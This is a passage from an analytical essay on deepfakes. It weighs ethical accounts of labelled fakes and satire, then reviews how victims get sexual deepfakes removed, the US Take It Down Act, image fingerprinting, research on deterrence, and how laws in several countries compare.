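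If someone shares the picture with a clear label, the harms of deception largely disappear. On the harm-based account, sharing it is still wrong if it humiliates the woman depicted. Rini and Cohen also condemn it, because the label gives her no say in what the picture shows. For Kirkpatrick, a label changes nothing essential, just as a forged signature is still a forgery when the bank spots it. But a forger wants the bank to accept the signature, whereas a person who labels a fake says openly that the woman did not do what it shows, so it is hard to see how the maker has presented the act as hers. Kirkpatrick replies that the wrong lies in using her face as raw material, whatever viewers believe. That reply is consistent, but it will mainly persuade people who already accept that she has authority over such uses.

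Satire is difficult for all three accounts. A joke that loses a politician votes harms him, but so does an accurate news report, so the harm-based account must distinguish justified harms from unjustified ones. Rini and Cohen face a similar problem, since interviewers routinely make politicians answer unwelcome questions. They therefore count only illegitimate pressure to speak as a harm. Their account sensibly separates the two Spanish videos, because nobody needed Pedro Sánchez to deny having been on "Corruption Island", whereas the confession video attributed invented words to people about accusations they were still fighting.

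Kirkpatrick permits a crude cartoon of a politician, because the cartoonist interprets the subject through their own skill, but objects to software that processes the politician's face. By that reasoning, "Corruption Island" wronged Sánchez, but a hand-drawn version of the same joke would not have. The reply is that a deepfake, unlike a cartoon, makes the artist's work hard to tell apart from the real person. That is a good argument against a realistic fake, but "Corruption Island" was obviously a parody. A defender of such satire might do better to accept that it wrongs the politician slightly and argue that the public's interest in mocking the powerful outweighs the wrong, a defence nobody could make of a sexualised picture of a classmate.

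## Getting the image removed and its maker held to account

Most people who find a sexual deepfake of themselves want it taken down before they want anyone punished. Since May 2026, American law has set a deadline for sites to remove such images, but it covers only nude or explicitly sexual pictures and helps only if the site complies.

### Finding and reporting the copies

RAINN, an American organisation that supports survivors of sexual violence, advises people in *How To Report & Remove Non-Consensual Intimate Images (NCII) Online* to save evidence before reporting the picture to the platform. Victims usually have to find each copy themselves. For *Mapping the Burden*, Harlan, Jo and Crockett (2026) went through the reporting process on seven large platforms. They warn that repeated searches can push a picture up in search results, and that spyware may show an abusive partner what the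 victim is looking for. Searching also won't find pictures in private chats.

Li, Kennon and colleagues (2025), in *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*, interviewed 13 Americans who had tried to report intimate images, real or synthetic. After one woman blocked and unblocked the man threatening her, Reddit wouldn't let her report him. When she deleted his messages on Discord, she lost the evidence she needed to report him there. Another participant, who no longer had their stolen photographs, had to find them on the abusive site and take screenshots. They did this six times because reports failed or someone posted the pictures again.

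Ten of the 13 said how long it took before they could stop reporting. Three could stop within a day, while the other seven took between several months and three years. All three were minors at the time, and platforms' stricter treatment of child abuse images may explain the speed. However, two other minors waited months. The researchers sought out people with long experience of reporting, so slow cases are probably over-represented.

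In 2024, copyright complaints were far more effective at getting AI-generated nudes removed from X than reports under the policy written for victims. For *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) posted 50 such images of five invented women from ten new accounts. They reported 25 as copyright infringement and 25 as non-consensual nudity. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within 25 hours and temporarily suspended the accounts that had posted them. It removed none of the others within three weeks.

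X seems to have handled the copyright reports in batches, one for each invented woman, so the 25 nudity reports may amount to only five independent tests. If X removed a share r of such pictures, the chance of five failures in a row would be

(1 − r)⁵

This falls below 5% only when r is above about 45%. The audit therefore can't show that X ignored every nudity report in 2024, but the contrast with copyright is too large to be chance. The pictures X removed had as few views as the ones it left up, an average of eight each, so a low priority for little-seen pictures wouldn't explain the difference.

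Copyright is a poor substitute for a privacy rule, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also argue in *A Law of One's Own*. The photographer normally owns the rights, so Julie Yukari's fiancé, who took the picture that strangers altered, would have had to file the claim. A scene generated with an identity adapter may not copy any particular photograph. X also asks for a name and street address on its copyright form and passes them on to the person who posted the picture.

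Reporting options have improved since the audit, though unevenly. Harlan and colleagues found that the rules of Reddit, TikTok and Meta now explicitly cover AI-generated images. X's rules still referred to pictures that "were taken or appear to be taken" without consent, wording that fits AI-generated images poorly because nobody took them. A table published by Indicator, a site that investigates online deception, shows that Google Search lets people report content that falsely portrays them in a sexual act, while Bluesky accepts reports only from logged-in users.

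### The 48-hour rule

The main legal change is the Take It Down Act, which became American law on 19 May 2025. Its criminal ban on knowingly publishing real or synthetic intimate images without consent took effect immediately, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Publishing an image of an adult is a crime only if it causes harm or is meant to, while for an image of a minor it is enough that the publisher meant to abuse or harass the child or to arouse somebody. The Act also bans threats to publish such images.

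Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such a picture within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove "known identical copies". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, enforces this duty. The law firm Orrick's summary, *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), puts the penalty at up to $53,088 per violation. The FTC (2026) opened a complaints website on the first day, and its *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) tells victims to use it if 48 hours pass without a removal or a reply. Victims can't sue the platform themselves under the Act.

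The FTC has also sent warning letters to 12 companies whose tools undress people in photographs, because the companies appeared to offer victims no way to request removal. The FTC says in the letters that they are not a formal finding. They concern how the companies handle removal, since the Act doesn't ban making such pictures or selling the tools.

The Act's definitions leave out much of what Grok produced. An image counts as intimate only if it shows uncovered genitals, a bare female nipple, sexual fluids or a sexual act, or something close to these, so a picture of a woman in a bikini doesn't qualify. The criminal ban covers a synthetic picture only if a reasonable person could not distinguish it from a genuine one. That condition makes sense for harm that depends on deception, but someone who publishes a degrading picture that is obviously fake could escape the ban.

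A short deadline also invites false reports. Harlan and colleagues write that the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which runs a helpline for victims, warns that the Act has no safeguards against malicious complaints and protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith. Someone whose lawful picture is removed may therefore have no recourse. American copyright law, by contrast, lets people contest the removal of material they posted and penalizes knowingly false claims.

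Harlan and colleagues still want platforms to remove a reported picture first and check it afterwards, with a proper appeal. If leaving up a genuine abuse image during the check does ten times as much harm as wrongly hiding a lawful one, removing first is better as long as more than one report in 11 is valid. This argument is good for ordinary cases but weaker for satire in the last days of a campaign, when a temporary removal can do as much damage as a permanent one. It also depends on the appeal, which the Act doesn't require.

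### Blocking re-uploads

Platforms can use a fingerprint, a short code calculated from an image, to recognise a picture they have already removed. A simple method shrinks the picture to a grid of 8 by 8 grey squares and writes 1 for each square brighter than the average and 0 for the rest, giving 64 digits. Saving the file at a lower quality changes few of these digits, so software treats two pictures as the same if their fingerprints differ in, say, no more than ten places.

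Raising that limit catches more altered copies but also wrongly flags more innocent pictures. If the digits were coin tosses, two unrelated pictures would differ in ten or fewer places about once in 100 million comparisons. A platform that checked each upload against a million fingerprints would then wrongly flag about one innocent picture in 100. With a limit of 16 places, each innocent upload would match about 39 fingerprints by accident. Real systems use longer fingerprints to reduce such errors, but they still have to set a limit.

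Cropping a picture, flipping it or adding a wide border can change enough digits of its fingerprint to take it past the limit for a match. A new picture generated from the same photograph has a different fingerprint altogether. The Act's duty to remove "identical copies" doesn't cover these variants. Before their audit, Li and colleagues found that reporting one picture on X didn't remove its duplicates, even when the same account had posted them all.

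StopNCII, a voluntary registry, lets people submit digital fingerprints of their pictures without sending the pictures. Participating platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Reddit and X, can then block matching uploads. But a woman who has only heard about a picture has no file to fingerprint. The registry also can't block pictures on sites that don't take part, or in end-to-end encrypted chats, where the company running the service can't see the images. It therefore couldn't have blocked the pictures of a former partner that Jesse shared in WhatsApp groups.

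Fingerprinting works better for images of children than for images of adults. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (Ding and Suresh, 2025) points out that sexual images of children are illegal whatever the circumstances, so the authorities can build databases of known ones. A picture of an adult doesn't show whether she consented, and usually only she can say whether she did.

### Identifying the maker

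A public request to Grok shows the user's username, but perhaps only X knows their real name. Police can ask X for it. Techdirt, an American technology blog, reports several arrests of people accused of making child abuse images with Grok, some after X reported the users. Grok's developer has also sued a user over such images while facing lawsuits over them itself.

Adults seem to get less help. Li and colleagues cite a survey in which fewer than 30% of adults who reported intimate-image abuse to the police found it useful. SVPA, an American group that campaigns against sexual violence, says virtually no laws deal with online sexual exploitation of adults across borders. A victim may therefore know who made the picture but find no authority willing to act if that person lives in another country.

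Private investigators are a risky alternative. In October 2026 the FTC (2026) announced that a court had temporarily halted a firm accused of misleading victims of sexual extortion by promising to identify the criminals and end the attacks.

### Whether the law deters makers

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, by Cuevas and Ribeiro, is the best test so far, and it found no drop in activity after two events in 2025. The House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act on 28 April, and MrDeepfakes, then the best-known site for sexual deepfakes, closed on 5 May after losing a service provider. Cuevas and Ribeiro tracked three other forums from November 2024 to September 2025.

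To estimate what would have happened otherwise, they built a "synthetic control" for each deepfake section from other pornographic sections of the same forum:

expected posts in week t = w₁Y₁(t) + w₂Y₂(t) + … + wₙYₙ(t)

Each Y is the number of posts in one comparison section. The weights w add up to 1, and the researchers chose them so that the weighted sum matched the number of posts in the deepfake section as closely as possible before the two events. Any later gap between actual and expected posts is the estimated effect.

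| Forum and section | Weekly posts compared with expectation | Rank of the change among all sections tested |
|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, AI-generated | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, fakes | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, celebrities | −65 | 8th of 48 |
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |

The significance test is the deepfake section's rank among the sections compared. If the events had no effect, it would rank first of 27 about 3.7% of the time. On 4chan there were only ten sections, so even ranking first would happen by chance 10% of the time, and that result is weaker evidence than the size of the effect suggests. The section is at least relevant, since 86.1% of a sample of 1,000 opening posts asked for synthetic sexual images.

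Some MrDeepfakes users presumably moved to these forums, but that can hardly explain the whole rise. MrDeepfakes collected 48,734 posts over seven years, or about 130 a week, and Website A alone gained more than five times that weekly average.

Cuevas and Ribeiro sometimes write that the Act's passage caused the increases, but their design can't separate the Act's effect from that of the closure of MrDeepfakes. On Website A, the rise began in mid-March, around a deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act. Image generators also improved during these months, which would increase deepfake posts without affecting the other sections used for comparison.

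Their data also end almost eight months before the 48-hour duty began. They are decent evidence that a new criminal ban did not scare people off these forums, but they don't show whether fast removal works. Fast removal may have little effect on these forums, because Website A offers no way to request it and 4chan's posts often vanish before anyone could process a request. Other users may have saved the picture by then.

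### What other laws cover

In England and Wales it is an offence to share an intimate image of an adult without consent, even if the image is synthetic. Since February 2026 it has also been an offence to make a synthetic one without consent, or to ask someone else to make it. The man in Öhman's example, who makes a pornographic deepfake that nobody else will ever see, would be breaking this law, though the police would have no way of knowing. The British government has also announced a 48-hour removal rule like the American one.

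Minnesota has banned "nudification" technology. Grok's developer sued in July 2026 to block the law, arguing that it violates free speech. Mike Masnick of Techdirt, who has no sympathy for such apps, thinks the law is so broad that the company should win.

One of the European Union's two relevant laws, the AI Act, requires developers to put machine-readable marks in synthetic content and those who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose that they did so. These duties start on 2 August 2026. Obvious satire needs only a discreet notice. The disclosure duty doesn't apply to personal, non-professional use, so it covers a political party but not a pupil who alters a classmate's photograph.

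The other law, the Digital Services Act, makes large platforms assess and reduce the risks they create. As Fontana and colleagues note, the European Commission opened a formal investigation of X under this law in early 2026 over sexual images made with Grok. In June, Harlan and colleagues described the investigation as still under way. The Commission is examining whether X properly assessed the risks before launching the tool. The investigation could lead to a large fine but wouldn't compensate the women in the pictures.

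In 2025, Denmark's government proposed a broader bill that would use copyright law to let anyone demand the removal of a realistic digital imitation of their face, body or voice that someone had shared without their consent, whether or not it was sexual. The bill would make an exception for parody and satire. It is consistent with Kirkpatrick's view that people should control the use of their own likeness.

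Walker reports that the United States has almost no federal law on election deepfakes, while many states require labels on potentially deceptive advertisements. Courts have been wary of stricter laws. In 2024, California passed one law against spreading deceptive election deepfakes and another requiring large platforms to remove or label them. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement with a synthetic Kamala Harris, sued. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down the first law for violating free speech and the second because federal law shields platforms from liability for what users post. This was only one trial court's decision, so other states' laws could still survive, especially if they only require a label.

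British election law is older still. Ball reports that Vijay Rangarajan of the Electoral Commission told the panel the Commission has to apply laws from 1983 and 2000, which he called very out of date.

| Law or proposal | Sexualised edit | Non-sexual edit of a private person | Altered video of a politician |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | Removal and prosecution, if nude or explicit | No | Only if sexual |
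| Offences in England and Wales | Making, requesting and sharing | No | Only if sexual |
| EU AI Act | Label, if the use is professional | Label, if the use is professional | Label, lighter for satire |
| Danish proposal | Removal, if realistic | Removal, if realistic | Removal, except parody and satire |
| US state election laws | No | No | Usually a label, near an election |

People harmed by non-sexual edits mostly have to rely on older laws, and whether those laws apply is largely a matter of chance. Ashley Hetherington filmed her own TikTok, so she can probably use copyright against the accounts that altered it. Nekima Levy Armstrong probably can't, because the photograph of her arrest seems to have come from the government. She probably can't sue the federal government for libel either, because Americans generally aren't allowed to. The gun-shop owner whom strangers mistook for an ICE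 agent couldn't rely even on the Danish proposal, because nobody had copied his face. His best claim would be for defamation against each person who posted his name.
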